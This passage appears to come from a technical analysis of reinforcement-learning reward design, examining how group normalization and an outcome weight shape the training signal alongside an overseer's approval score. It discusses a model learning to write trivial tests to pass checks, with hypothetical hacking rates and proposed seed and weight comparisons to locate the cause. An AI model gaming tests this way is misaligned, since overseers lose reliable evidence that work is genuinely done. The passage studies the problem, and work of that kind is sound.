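The first row gives little cause for concern, because average approval still differs from prompt to prompt. Within groups, however, the average spread of the overseer's approval scores has fallen sharply and is now about as small as that of the weighted outcome. At step 500, approval is equal within 80 of the 100 groups. In 20 of these, the outcomes are equal too, so those groups have no effect. In the other 60, the outcome alone determines the advantages, at full strength.

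Approval's average correlation with the advantage is 0.98 at both steps, but the average covers 90 groups at step 50 and only 20 at step 500. Without the group counts, a designer would conclude that approval still controls training. The last two rows separate the causes of the outcome's growing share. As approval flattened, the outcome's share of the reward variance rose from 5% to 19%, which would have happened without normalization. Dividing by each group's standard deviation accounts for the rest of the rise at step 500, from 19% to 76%.

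These figures describe the training signal, so measuring its effect on behaviour requires a comparison run with w = 0, in which flat groups provide no reward signal. Suppose the model ends this run writing trivial tests for 3% of the problems, compared with 61% at w = 0.1. If the gap is consistent across several random seeds, the outcome term is responsible for most of the hacking. One run per weight is not enough, because two runs in the length-penalty experiment that differed only in their seed ended 25 percentage points apart in accuracy.

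Another run at w = 0.05 helps show whether the weight has cancelled. If hacking reaches 58% there, the weight seems to make little difference as long as it is above zero. The same result could arise if the hack is so easy to learn that even a weak incentive is enough, so the designer should also compare when hacking appears in the two runs. If it takes about twice as long at half the weight, the weight still has an effect, and training ran long enough to hide the difference. If it appears at the same time in both runs, either the normalizer or Adam has cancelled the weight. Repeating both runs without dividing by the standard deviation can separate these causes. If the smaller weight then delays the hack, the normalizer was responsible.
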